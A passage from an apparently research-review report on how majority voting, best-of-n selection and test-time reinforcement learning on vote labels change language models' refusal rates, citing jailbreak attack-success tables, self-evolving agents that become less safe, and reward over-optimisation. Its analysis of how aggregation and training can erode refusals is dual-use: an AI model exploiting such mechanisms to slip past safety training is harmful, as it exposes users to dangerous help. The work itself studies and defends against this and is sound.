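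Uniform refusals can therefore gain from similarity, but how much depends on how similarity is measured. A rule based on shared words would directly favor stock phrases. A rule based on meaning may also score compliant answers as very similar, because they all discuss the same subject. Sakai and colleagues compared the reasoning behind different answers to one question and got raw similarities between 0.88 and 0.99. After they subtracted the average for the question, the values ranged from −0.68 to 0.64. With raw values that close together, the result would depend more on how many candidates refuse or comply and less on how uniform the refusals are.

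Oh and Lee trained their measure on mathematics, trivia and general-knowledge questions to place answers that reached the same conclusion close together. It is unclear where the measure would place refusals relative to compliant answers.

Sakai and colleagues' own method gives a minority another way to win if its samples agree closely. Each group of samples keeps a share of its vote that depends on how far its members agree, and passes the rest to groups with similar reasoning. For example, ten groups might comply while six refuse. Each refusing group is unanimous and keeps its whole vote. The compliant groups are divided internally, so each keeps half its vote and splits the other half evenly between refusing groups and other compliant groups. After votes are passed on repeatedly until they settle, refusal wins with 9.3 of the 16.

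However, a group normally passes no votes to groups whose reasoning points in the opposite direction. If no other group is similar to it, it divides the votes it passes on evenly among all the others. Refusals would therefore gain votes mainly if the compliant candidates reasoned like them, for example by discussing the danger at length and then helping anyway.

### When samples are not independent

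All the binomial figures assume that each candidate is an independent draw with the same r. This is usually close to true for separate samples from one model on one prompt. The assumption fails when the candidates share a random step.

A hypothetical system searches the web once and then draws all its candidates with the search results in the prompt. Half the time, the results make the request look suspicious and r is 0.5. The rest of the time, r is 0.1. The average is 0.3. If r were always 0.3, a vote of five would refuse 16.3% of the time and a vote of 15 would refuse 5.0% of the time. In this system, the rates are 25.4% and 25.0%. Adding candidates averages out the randomness in the sampling but not in the search. If the search results fully determine whether a candidate refuses, all the candidates agree and the vote has no effect.

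Using an average refusal rate in the formula causes a similar error. If every prompt had the 83.1% refusal rate that Larsen measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a vote of five samples would cut non-refusals from 16.9% to 3.7%. But on 68% of the prompts, the model's answers all had the same label, so a vote would change nothing. Much of the 16.9% probably comes from prompts where most samples do not refuse, and voting would make refusals even rarer on those prompts. A forecast for a real system has to apply the formula to each prompt separately and then average the results.

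### What a majority can mean

In mathematics, voting relies on the idea that an answer is more likely to be correct when several lines of reasoning reach it. Even there, agreement can be weak evidence. Bahuguna grouped the science questions by how strongly each model's samples agreed. In the group with the highest agreement, the most common answer was correct only 52.5% of the time for Qwen 2.5 7B and 28.6% for Llama 3 8B, which did better in its group with the least agreement.

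The idea is weaker still when a question has more than one acceptable answer. In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and Rosati (2023) asked OpenAI models to continue number sequences that fitted at least two rules, so the less common continuation was just as correct as the common one. The models were consistent 67% to 82% of the time, but they usually still gave substantial probability to the alternatives.

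A request such as the pyrotechnic question is more like those sequences than a sum, because the right answer depends on who is asking. r measures how often training and sampling lead the model to refuse, not the probability that the request is dangerous. Five refusals may also share one cause, such as an alarming word in the prompt, in which case they provide little more evidence than one.

Majority voting also treats a wrongful refusal and a harmful answer as equally bad. That may be reasonable for a request about a song lyric, but it is hard to defend for one about a toxin, where a developer might prefer to refuse even if fewer than half of the candidates do.

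## What voting changed in measured studies

No published study appears to have measured a model's refusals on both harmful and harmless prompts before and after adding a plain vote over several samples. Of the two studies that come close, one calculates majority refusal rates from repeated answers, and the other tests a defence that votes over altered copies of the prompt. Several others measure how voting affects accuracy on safety, medical and factual questions, which is only indirect evidence about refusals.

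### Refusal rates with and without a vote

Halloran (2025), in *MCP Safety Training*, tested whether small open models with access to a computer's files would refuse requests that could help an intruder. The requests had a friendly tone and avoided obvious warning words. Each model answered each of 115 harmful requests ten times. Halloran reports the share of all answers that were refusals, which is the refusal rate of a system that returns one sample. Halloran also reports the share of requests refused in more than half of the ten answers, which is the refusal rate when ten samples vote between refusing and complying and ties count as compliance. A third figure is the share of requests refused all ten times.

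Majority voting would have made refusals more common where they were already common. After extra safety training and with example requests added to its prompt, Llama 3.1 8B refused in 97% of single answers. A majority vote would have raised the refusal rate to 99.1%, cutting compliance from 3% to 0.9%. Before Halloran added any safeguards, the models refused much less, and the majority rate was lower than the single-answer rate. On average, the single-answer rate was 4.1 times the rate of unanimous refusal, and the majority rate was 3 times the unanimous rate. These are averages of ratios, so they show the direction of the effect better than its size, but the direction fits the binomial prediction.

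Voting had little effect on the overall refusal rate of a model whose refusals varied a great deal. With example requests in its prompt, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, refused in 64.3% of single answers and on 66.1% of requests by majority vote. If every request had carried the same 64.3% chance of refusal, a vote of ten would have refused about 74% of them, and only about 1% would have drawn ten refusals, but 19.3% did. The chance of refusal must therefore have differed widely between requests, so that voting increased refusals on some and reduced them on others, and these changes largely cancelled out.

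Halloran argues against using majority or average rates to judge safety, because one compliant run can be enough to give an intruder access. This objection applies to a voting system if each candidate acts before the vote, since the vote then comes too late to prevent harm. If the software instead compares the candidates before it runs any commands, the majority rate describes what the system does.

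Halloran's harmless requests were a weak test of over-refusal. The models complied with nearly all of them in all ten answers, so voting had almost no mistaken refusals to remove.

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured responses to XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe prompts that contain alarming words, before and after a vote, but the vote was part of a larger defence. *SmoothLLM* (2023) introduced this defence to protect models from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt, gets an answer to each, and takes a majority vote on whether the answers refuse or comply. It then returns one of the answers on the winning side.

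| Model | Unsafe prompts accepted: no defence | Unsafe prompts accepted: SmoothLLM | Safe prompts fully refused: no defence | Safe prompts fully refused: SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1% | 16.5% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.1% | 11.0% | 6.4% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% | 7.0% | 4.8% | 5.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 27.5% | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 31.5% | 28.1% | 0.8% | 4.8% |
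| Qwen2 7B | 15.0% | 11.0% | 8.0% | 14.9% |

With voting, all six models accepted slightly fewer unsafe prompts and refused more safe ones. On average, acceptance of unsafe prompts fell from 18.5% to 16.9%, while full refusal of safe prompts rose from 4.5% to 8.9%. Some of the new full refusals may have replaced partial ones. For Gemma, partial refusals of safe prompts fell from 16.8% to 7.6% as full refusals rose.

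The increase in refusals of safe prompts more likely came from altering the copies than from voting. Most of these models refused few of the safe prompts, so voting over identical copies should usually have made those refusals rarer. Llama's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 81% to 55% under SmoothLLM, which suggests that the alterations made prompts harder to understand. Zhang and colleagues did not test several unaltered copies of each prompt, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

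### Choosing the safe option in a test

*SafeLawBench* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of voting on safety questions, compared single answers from 20 models with a majority vote over five answers. Its 24,860 multiple-choice questions draw on legal material, mostly from mainland China and Hong Kong, and cover subjects such as domestic violence, privacy and consumer rights.

Voting raised average accuracy for 18 of the 20 models. GPT-4o gained 0.8 points, reaching 81.2%, and Llama 3.1 70B gained 2.4, reaching 76.6%. Vicuna 7B, an older open model whose answers varied most, gained the most. Models that nearly always repeated the same answer, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, hardly changed. Only Vicuna 13B lost accuracy, by 0.6 points. Its single-answer accuracy was the lowest, at 30.0%, and Cao and colleagues attribute the loss to this low accuracy combined with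 highly variable answers.

Cao and colleagues conclude that voting can improve safety, but their test measures whether a model recognises the correct legal answer. A model can choose the lawful option in a question about stalking and still help a user track a former partner. The scoring can also penalise caution, because every wrong option is illegal and a model that declines to choose scores no better than one that picks a wrong option.

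Some models refused questions, and Vicuna 7B refused the most, at 721, or about 3%. It also gained the most from voting. If the vote ignored responses that didn't choose an option, some of that gain could have come from replacing refusals with answers. Cao and colleagues give refusal counts for single answers but not for the vote, so their results can't confirm this.

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* comes closer to measuring harm, because clinicians labelled the consequences of each wrong option. It uses four measures of danger on its 200 radiology questions, including the rates of high-risk errors and unsafe answers. A high-risk error is a wrong choice that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement if a doctor acted on it. Unsafe answers are a stricter category, in which the chosen option directly supports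 an unsafe diagnosis, interpretation or recommendation.

The study compared single answers with self-consistency for eight models under three conditions, for a total of 24 model-condition pairs. In the first condition, the prompt contained only the question. In the second, it also contained text retrieved from a radiology website. In the third, it contained an explanation by clinicians that supported the correct answer, plus one distracting sentence.

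| Condition | Accuracy: single | Accuracy: vote | High-risk errors: single | High-risk errors: vote | Unsafe answers: single | Unsafe answers: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 79.3% | 80.0% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Retrieved text | 80.8% | 81.2% | 7.4% | 6.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Clinicians' explanation with distraction | 94.5% | 94.6% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Voting changed each condition's average by less than one point, and the mean change across the 24 pairs was under half a point (one question in 200) on every measure compared. Voting had little effect because the samples disagreed so little. When the models saw only the question, their agreement averaged 96.7%, where 100% means that every sample chose the same option.

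Better information had a far larger effect. In the study's main experiment, giving 34 models the clinicians' explanation without the distraction raised accuracy from 73.5% to 94.1%. High-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6%, and unsafe answers from 1.8% to 0.2%. These results are an upper limit on what good evidence could achieve, because the clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote the explanations. No hospital could supply such explanations for every question. Ordinary retrieved text reduced high-risk errors only to 9.6% and left unsafe answers at 1.9%.

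Voting between different models had similar limits. In the study, groups of three models did slightly worse on average than their best member. When given only the question, all three models chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions, so voting could not have corrected those errors.

### When the favourite answer is wrong

*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) shows mathematically that extra samples rapidly reduce a vote's errors when the correct answer is the model's most common one, but cannot correct a systematic bias towards a wrong answer. For example, if a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 50% of the time, a vote over 64 samples will be right only about 3% of the time.

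In Bahuguna's study of graduate-level science questions, described earlier, voting lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on 65.7% of the questions, an even larger share than for Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama's average accuracy still rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, because voting greatly improved accuracy on a few questions, by as much as 70 percentage points. Qwen's results are stronger evidence, since Llama's single answers were barely more accurate than the 25% expected from guessing.

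Stronger models can have the same problem. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) tested Google's Gemini on questions about what a video implies but doesn't show. A vote of three runs scored 77.38%, and a single call scored 78.54%. When Gemini misread a scene, for instance by counting the same person twice across two shots, it often made the same mistake in at least two of the three runs.

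A system could avoid some of this harm if it knew which questions to vote on. Bahuguna estimated the possible gain by using the correct answers to choose the best number of samples for each question. This raised accuracy to 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama, but these figures are somewhat too high because Bahuguna used the same samples to choose the number and to score it.

Bahuguna then used agreement among a few samples to decide how many to draw, without access to the correct answers. The system drew eight samples and returned the leading answer if at least 75% of them gave it. Otherwise, it took a vote among 64 samples. Qwen's accuracy was 36.8%, compared with 36.9% when the system always used 64 samples, and Llama's was 31.2%, compared with 31.3%. The rule saved computation but did not make wrong answers less likely to win.

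Bahuguna leaves open why Llama was least accurate on the questions where its samples agreed most. A model can repeat the same mistake across samples, but that alone does not explain the result.

The model's confidence in each answer was no better as a guide. When a Qwen sample differed from the most common answer, the model still typically gave that sample's chosen option at least 780 million times the probability of the next best, so a system could not safely dismiss these samples as low-confidence guesses. If minority refusals follow the same pattern, confidence would not show which ones to keep, but Bahuguna tested only science answers.

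These findings also matter when developers train a model on the winning answer, because a wrong favourite can then shape later answers as well.

### Answering only when the samples agree

Agreement was more useful when the system could withhold its answer. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested four models as agents that chose when to search for documents, read them and submit an answer. Each model attempted 200 questions ten times, and each question required facts from more than one passage. Mehta used these runs to compare taking a majority vote of three runs with answering only if all three agreed.

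| Model | Accuracy of a single run | Accuracy of a vote of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Questions answered under the unanimity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting added between 0.1 and 2.0 points. The unanimity rule added 6 to 14 points for every model except Gemini. When Gemini's three runs agreed, they were still wrong 26.6% of the time. Even with ten runs, Gemini's voting accuracy was 71.7%, slightly below that of a single run.

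Mehta attributes the small gains from voting to early mistakes. If an agent starts with a poor search, that search affects the rest of the run, and several runs can reach the same wrong answer through the same steps. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the agents took nearly the same steps each time and the most common answer was wrong. Neither rule can catch most of those errors.

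The accuracy gain from unanimity applies only to the questions the system answers, and the system withheld many correct answers along with wrong ones. Across all 200 questions, Llama's wrong answers fell from 26.4% to about 7%, but its correct answers also fell, from 73.6% to about 47%.

Mehta's results are consistent with Bahuguna's. In Bahuguna's test, the system always had to answer, and agreement determined only how many samples it used. Bahuguna's questions were also much harder for the models. Three of Mehta's four models were usually right when their runs agreed, whereas even Qwen's most consistent answers in Bahuguna's test were right only about half the time.

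A developer could adapt the unanimity rule to refusals by helping only if every candidate complies. A single refusal among three candidates would then block the answer. This would preserve refusals that a majority vote would discard, but it would also increase over-refusal. Mehta tested factual questions, so the results don't measure the size of either effect. The rule is simpler than abstention methods that offer a statistical guarantee on the error rate.

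### Votes over "I don't know"

There also appears to be no published comparison between single answers and voting in which "I don't know" can win. The closest evidence from language models is Chen and colleagues' TruthfulQA result, but their method asked a model to find the consensus instead of counting votes.

Researchers more often treat disagreement as a sign that the model does not know. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) drew seven answers and returned a claim only if at least four made it. Otherwise, the system abstained. The system can therefore abstain even when all seven samples give a definite answer, if no four of them agree. It can also answer when three samples say "I don't know", if the other four agree.

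*Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination (2026)* simulated voters with assigned levels of competence, who abstained when they had little confidence in their judgement. The majority vote among those who remained was usually more accurate than a majority vote of everyone. But when the confidence requirement was too strict, many competent voters also abstained, and accuracy fell. Samples from one language model may not abstain when they should, and they are more likely than the simulated voters to make the same mistake.

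Software may also fail to recognise an "I don't know" answer. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) altered the internal activity of five models to make them abstain more. Four usually abstained without attempting an answer. Qwen 3.5 abstained in 88% of its responses, but in 60% it expressed uncertainty and still attempted an answer. A program that extracts only the final answer would count those attempts as ordinary votes and discard the uncertainty.

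## Voting used as a training signal

When a system chooses an answer by vote, the vote affects only the answer that the user receives. The model doesn't change, so its next sample for that prompt has the same refusal probability, r. Some researchers also use the vote to train the model, which changes r and so affects even users who get a single sample with no vote.

### From a vote to a change in r

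Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the best-known version, test-time reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earned a high reward. It usually needs correct answers to calculate the reward, but this method needs only the questions:

1. The model samples 64 answers to a question.
2. Software extracts the final answer from each sample and takes the most common one as the label.
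3. Samples that match the label get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.
4. The software updates the model's weights using 32 of the samples, which makes the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely.
5. The updated model answers the next questions, and its samples decide the next labels.

On AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2%.

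The update depends on how far each reward is from the average for that prompt. Suppose 20 of the 32 samples refuse and "refusal" is the label. The average reward is 0.625, so each refusal's reward is 0.375 above average and each compliant answer's is 0.625 below. If all 32 samples refuse, every difference is zero and the prompt does not contribute to the update. The model therefore learns directly only from prompts with mixed samples, which are also the prompts where aggregation matters.

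He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derived an upper limit for one round of training. If the majority answer has probability p, the round can raise it to at most

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model close to its previous version. With β = 1 and a two-way vote, a prompt with r = 0.6 could reach 0.80 after one round, 0.92 after two and 0.97 after three. A prompt with r = 0.4 could fall to 0.20, 0.08 and 0.03. Real updates move only part of the way, but in the same direction. He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more likely, the model ends up giving the initial majority answer every time. By then, the minority refusals that another aggregation rule might have rescued no longer appear among the candidates.

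### Harmful prompts mixed into mathematics

Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, measured how this training affects safety. They trained five Qwen and Llama models (0.5 to 8 billion parameters) on AMC competition mathematics for 250 steps, with 64 votes per prompt. After training on mathematics alone, attack success changed by three points or less in 13 of 15 combinations of model and test set.

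They then added 60% as many jailbreak prompts as there were mathematics problems, drawn from one of three collections. The third collection, Llama artifacts, contains attacks tuned to work on Llama 3 8B. The table shows attack success before and after training, measured on held-out prompts from the same collection. A safety classifier, LlamaGuard 3 8B, judged the answers.

| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama artifacts |
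|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% |
| Llama 1B | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% |
| Llama 3B | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% |
| Llama 8B | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% |

Khattar and colleagues conclude that the training reinforces whichever behaviour dominates on the added prompts. The 12 combinations where attack success started below 50% fit this well, since it fell in 11 and stayed at 1% in the other. Of the three that started above 50%, only Qwen 1.5B became more harmful. Llama 8B barely changed, and attack success for Qwen 0.5B fell from 74% to zero, the opposite of what the conclusion predicts.

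The one increase, of 12 points, is also weak evidence because measurements of the same untrained models on the same collection differed between experiments. Qwen 1.5B started at 82% here and 76% in the mathematics-only experiment. Llama 1B started at 18% here and 0% there, a larger difference than the increase.

The added prompts also cannot explain every decrease. The attack success rate against Llama 3B on WildJailbreak fell from 35% to 5% after training on mathematics alone, a larger drop than when the training included harmful prompts.

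A lower attack success rate doesn't necessarily mean more refusals, because a model that produces nonsense also gives no harmful help. After training with WildJailbreak prompts, Llama 1B often answered mathematics questions with "This is a classic problem, and the answer is 0". It got 1.2% of them right, down from 6.2% before training. Some of the apparent gain in safety could come from this breakdown. Separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts would help show whether it does, but Khattar and colleagues report only attack success and mathematics accuracy.

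In every mix, mathematics accuracy was between 1.5 and 14 points lower than after training on mathematics alone, even though the researchers ran these comparisons for 350 steps so that the models saw about as much mathematics. Both Qwen models still finished above their starting accuracy. Qwen 1.5B, for example, rose from 24.0% to between 32.3% and 36.0%, compared with 37.7% without the harmful prompts. The Llama models finished below their starting accuracy in eight of nine mixes.

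### Stock endings and the choice of label

Khattar and colleagues attribute the stronger effect on refusals to how the software extracts labels, which is by using the last token of each answer. Refusals tend to end in the same few phrases, so many of them get the same label. Harmful answers end in many different ways, so their votes are spread across different labels.

This could explain the result for Qwen 0.5B. At its starting attack success rate of 74%, a typical set of 64 samples might contain 47 harmful answers and 17 refusals. If the refusals all end alike and no more than 16 harmful answers share an ending, refusal wins the plurality vote. Training then rewards only the 17 refusals. At starting rates of 82% and 90%, there would be only about 12 and 6 refusals, so a common harmful ending could more easily outnumber them. That fits the other two results, but three combinations of model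 and test set are too few to test the idea.

The training therefore reinforces the most common label, which can belong to a minority of the samples.

Independent evidence suggests that refusals are more uniform than harmful answers. In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured entropy, which is low when a model strongly favours a few possible next tokens, over 1,000 jailbreak attempts. In all four models they tested, safe refusals had lower average entropy than harmful answers (0.48 versus 1.16 for Llama 3.1 8B). Lower entropy makes repeated samples more alike, though these averages cover whole answers, not just the last token.

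Changing the extraction rule changes what the training rewards. In preliminary experiments, Khattar and colleagues gave every answer without a number the same empty label. This seemed to make refusals increase more, although not for every model and attack. The rule does not distinguish refusals from harmful answers that contain no numbers. One possible explanation for the increase is that harmful instructions contain quantities or numbered steps more often than refusals do, so the rule rewards refusals more often.

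The researchers also tried giving no reward when the winning label was not a number. For Qwen 0.5B with JailbreakV-28k prompts, this prevented both the fall in attack success and the loss of mathematics accuracy. However, this filter did not reliably stop specially crafted prompts from making some models more harmful.

### Harmless prompts can also weaken refusals

In another experiment, Khattar and colleagues replaced the harmful prompts with 50 ordinary requests from UltraFeedback, a collection of instructions for training chat models. Attack success on JailbreakV-28k rose for all five models, from 4% to 20% for Llama 3B, from 9% to 22% for Llama 1B and from 27% to 38% for Qwen 0.5B. It rose by only three points for Qwen 1.5B and two for Llama 8B.

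All five models had resisted most of these attacks before training, so reinforcing the majority response to each prompt could not by itself have produced the increase. Khattar and colleagues suggest that rewarding the models for following ordinary instructions made them more willing to follow harmful ones too. If so, the increase did not depend on voting over responses to harmful prompts, and a developer who removed every such prompt from the training data could still end up with a less safe model.

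### When majority labels can be trusted

The research on label reliability uses questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error. First, the sampled majority can differ from the model's true most common answer by chance. For a two-way choice, this happens with probability at most exp(−2m × d²), where m is the number of votes and d is the distance between the true probability of either answer and one half. With 64 votes, the limit is 28% when d is 0.1 and 0.6% when d is 0.2. Second, the model's true most common answer can be wrong. More samples can't fix this, either in training or in a one-off vote. If a model usually helps with a dangerous request, a larger vote will more reliably reward it for helping.

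Wrong labels do little harm in mathematics. In one AIME 2024 run, Zuo and colleagues found that the initial majority label was correct for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The wrong answers were so scattered that most didn't match the wrong label either, so they rightly got no reward. In a two-way vote between refusing and complying, however, a wrong label gives every sample the wrong reward.

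*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives another reason why wrong labels can be harmless. Each update trains the model on many prompts. In batches of 64 to 128, a prompt's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. Errors on different mathematics problems pushed the model in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out. The update was still expected to make correct answers more likely on 82% of the 76 prompts whose majority answer was wrong.

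The errors cancel only if they are unrelated. Wilson and colleagues reversed about 20% of the rewards at random, and the average direction of the update hardly changed. When they reversed the same share by a rule based on answer length, the update's similarity to the correct direction fell from about 1 to 0.29. Refusals of different requests resemble one another, so rewards for refusing may well add up across prompts instead of cancelling. The same could be true of rewards for complying, which would fit the UltraFeedback result. Neither possibility has been tested directly. Khattar and colleagues also used batches of only eight prompts, so each prompt's own reward probably mattered more.

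Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems and found a less reassuring result. Accuracy fell on 21.6% of problems during training, while only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Average scores did not show these losses. Llama 3.2 3B's score on the MATH-500 problem set rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, even though the model got worse on 53.8% of the problems. On problems that ended badly, the correct answer often won votes early in training, then disappeared and rarely returned.

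Repetition may account for part of the difference. Wilson and colleagues trained on fresh, varied prompts for about 20 steps, whereas Lin and colleagues trained repeatedly on small, fixed sets of questions. Wilson and colleagues expect errors to build up when a model trains repeatedly on the same prompts. The safety experiments also reused prompts, drawing eight per step for 250 steps from a mix of about 130, so each prompt came up about 15 times. The choice of model matters too, because Lin and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8% of the MATH-500 problems.

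Proposed fixes protect minority answers or bring in outside evidence. Lin and colleagues give a small reward to any losing answer that has at least a quarter of the votes, as long as the winning answer is still changing often. Combined with two other safeguards, this cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0% for Llama 3.2 3B. A similar rule could preserve minority refusals during training, but it would equally protect harmful minority answers.

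Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, check each answer by running code and give confirmed answers extra votes. This raised the AIME 2024 score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.8% to 20.8%. Code can't check in the same way whether a request deserved a refusal, so a safety version would need another judge.

### Training on selected answers

Developers can also train a model on the answers chosen by best-of-n selection. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes a typical procedure. The model writes 32 answers to each prompt, and a reward model picks the best one. The developers fine-tune the model on 2,048 of these chosen answers, then repeat the process.

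If the reward model always preferred a compliant answer, a refusal would enter the training data only when all 32 samples refused. For a prompt with r = 0.9, that happens 3.4% of the time, so the model would usually learn to help with a request it had refused 90% of the time. If the reward model always preferred refusals, a refusal would enter the training data 96.6% of the time, even for a prompt with r = 0.1. No published study appears to have measured refusal rates before and after this kind of training.

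The nearest evidence comes from other forms of self-training. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding tasks and learns from trying to solve them. After this training, the coding models refused fewer of the requests for harmful code in RedCode-Gen. The researchers also trained two 7-billion-parameter models this way themselves and tested them every 10 steps. Over 200 steps, the share of safe answers to another set of harmful requests trended downwards. The training rewarded success at ordinary programming, which again suggests that practice at completing tasks can weaken refusals. But it used neither a majority vote nor a reward model, so these results don't predict the size of the effect for best-of-n.

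Training without safety labels can also strengthen refusals. Shen and colleagues rewarded each model for its lowest-entropy answers to 15,000 prompts, and many of those answers were refusals. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B resisted 99.1% of jailbreak attempts, up from 84.3%. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instruction-following, rose from 50.0 to 51.9, so the model had not simply begun to refuse everything. However, AlpacaEval is not designed to detect refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

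A system can learn from its own outputs without changing the model's weights. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B collect strategies from earlier programming tasks and then put them in its prompt. Its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and attack success rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also reports that agents became less safe after learning from harmless experience. Adding experience of refusing reduced the unsafe behaviour but made the agents over-refuse.

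## How best-of-n selection treats refusals

Best-of-n returns the candidate that the reward model scores highest, regardless of how many candidates refuse. A single refusal can beat 15 compliant answers, and vice versa. The effect on refusals depends on r, on n and on how the scores of refusals compare with those of compliant answers. The figures in this section are calculated from assumed scores unless a study is named.

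As with an LLM judge, only the order of the scores matters in best-of-n, so a reward model that ranks every answer correctly always picks the best sample. Training on the same scores also depends on how far apart they are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model with a perfect ranking can still teach a language model very slowly when its scores are too close together.

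### The two extremes

If the reward model scores every compliant answer above every refusal, the system refuses only when all n candidates are refusals. This has probability rⁿ, where r is the refusal rate for a single sample, the same as for a vote that discards refusals. At r = 0.9, the system refuses 18.5% of the time with 16 candidates and 0.1% of the time with 64.

If the reward model scores every refusal above every compliant answer, the system complies only if all n candidates comply, which has probability (1 − r)ⁿ. At r = 0.1, a single sample complies 90% of the time, but a system with 16 candidates complies only 18.5% of the time.

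These limits hold for any reward model, so a developer who knows r can calculate the worst case without knowing anything about the scores. At r = 0.99, for example, best-of-16 complies at most 14.9% of the time, about 15 times the 1% rate for a single sample.

### When the scores overlap

A reward model may well score a careful refusal above a poor answer, and a good answer above a curt refusal. In a simple example, r is 0.5, every refusal scores 1, and the scores of compliant answers follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). A refusal then outscores a randomly chosen compliant answer 84% of the time.

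The system returns a refusal if at least one candidate refuses and no compliant candidate scores above 1. The calculation has three steps:

1. A single candidate scores 1 or less with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8413 = 0.9207, so all n candidates do so with probability 0.9207ⁿ.
2. That figure includes sets with no refusal in them, where all n candidates comply and score below 1. These have probability 0.4207ⁿ.
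3. Subtracting them gives the chance of returning a refusal, 0.9207ⁿ − 0.4207ⁿ.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved the general version of this formula in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. The chance that best-of-n returns a given answer is the chance that all n candidates score no higher than that answer, minus the chance that they all score lower.

The table shows how often the system refuses at r = 0.5.

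| Candidates | Every compliant answer scores higher | Scores overlap | Every refusal scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 6% | 69% | 94% |
| 16 | under 0.01% | 27% | almost 100% |
| 64 | almost 0% | 0.5% | almost 100% |

With overlapping scores, the refusal rate rises to a peak of 71% at three candidates and drops below 50% at nine. Refusals all score 1, so adding more of them doesn't raise the best refusal score, whereas adding compliant answers tends to raise the best compliant score. A set of four contains two compliant answers on average, and the better one typically scores about 0.6, below a refusal. A set of 16 contains about eight, and the best one typically scores about 1.4, above a refusal.

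Average scores therefore matter most when n is small, and the upper tail (the rare, very high scores) matters most when n is large. A developer who tested this system with four candidates would conclude that best-of-n makes it more cautious. With 64 candidates, the same reward model would remove almost every refusal. The reversal also happens on prompts the model usually refuses, but at a larger n. At r = 0.9, the system refuses 94% of the time with four candidates, 77% with 16 and 36% with 64.

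The refusal rate falls more slowly as n grows if fewer compliant answers outscore the refusals. If only 1% did, instead of 16%, the refusal rate at r = 0.5 would still be 73% with 64 candidates, and would not fall below 50% until n reached 139.

This example is only an illustration, and its assumptions need evidence. Real refusals don't all get the same score. If their scores varied more than those of compliant answers, adding candidates could make refusals more common. For example, if every compliant answer scored 1 and refusals followed the bell curve, the system would refuse 31% of the time with four candidates and 99.5% of the time with 64. If no compliant answer could score as high as a good refusal, a larger n would only make refusals more common. Which of these cases is closest to reality depends on how actual reward models score refusals and compliant answers.

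*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated the upper tail of the reward scores for 500 prompts, using 1,024 answers to each, and found that it varied widely between prompts. A developer would therefore need the scores of refusals and compliant answers on each kind of prompt, with enough samples to estimate the tail at the intended n.

### Reward over-optimisation

In the overlapping example, refusals disappear even if the reward model is right that the winning answers are better. When the reward model is wrong, selecting more strongly for high scores stops improving the answers and can make them worse, a second problem that researchers call reward over-optimisation or reward hacking.

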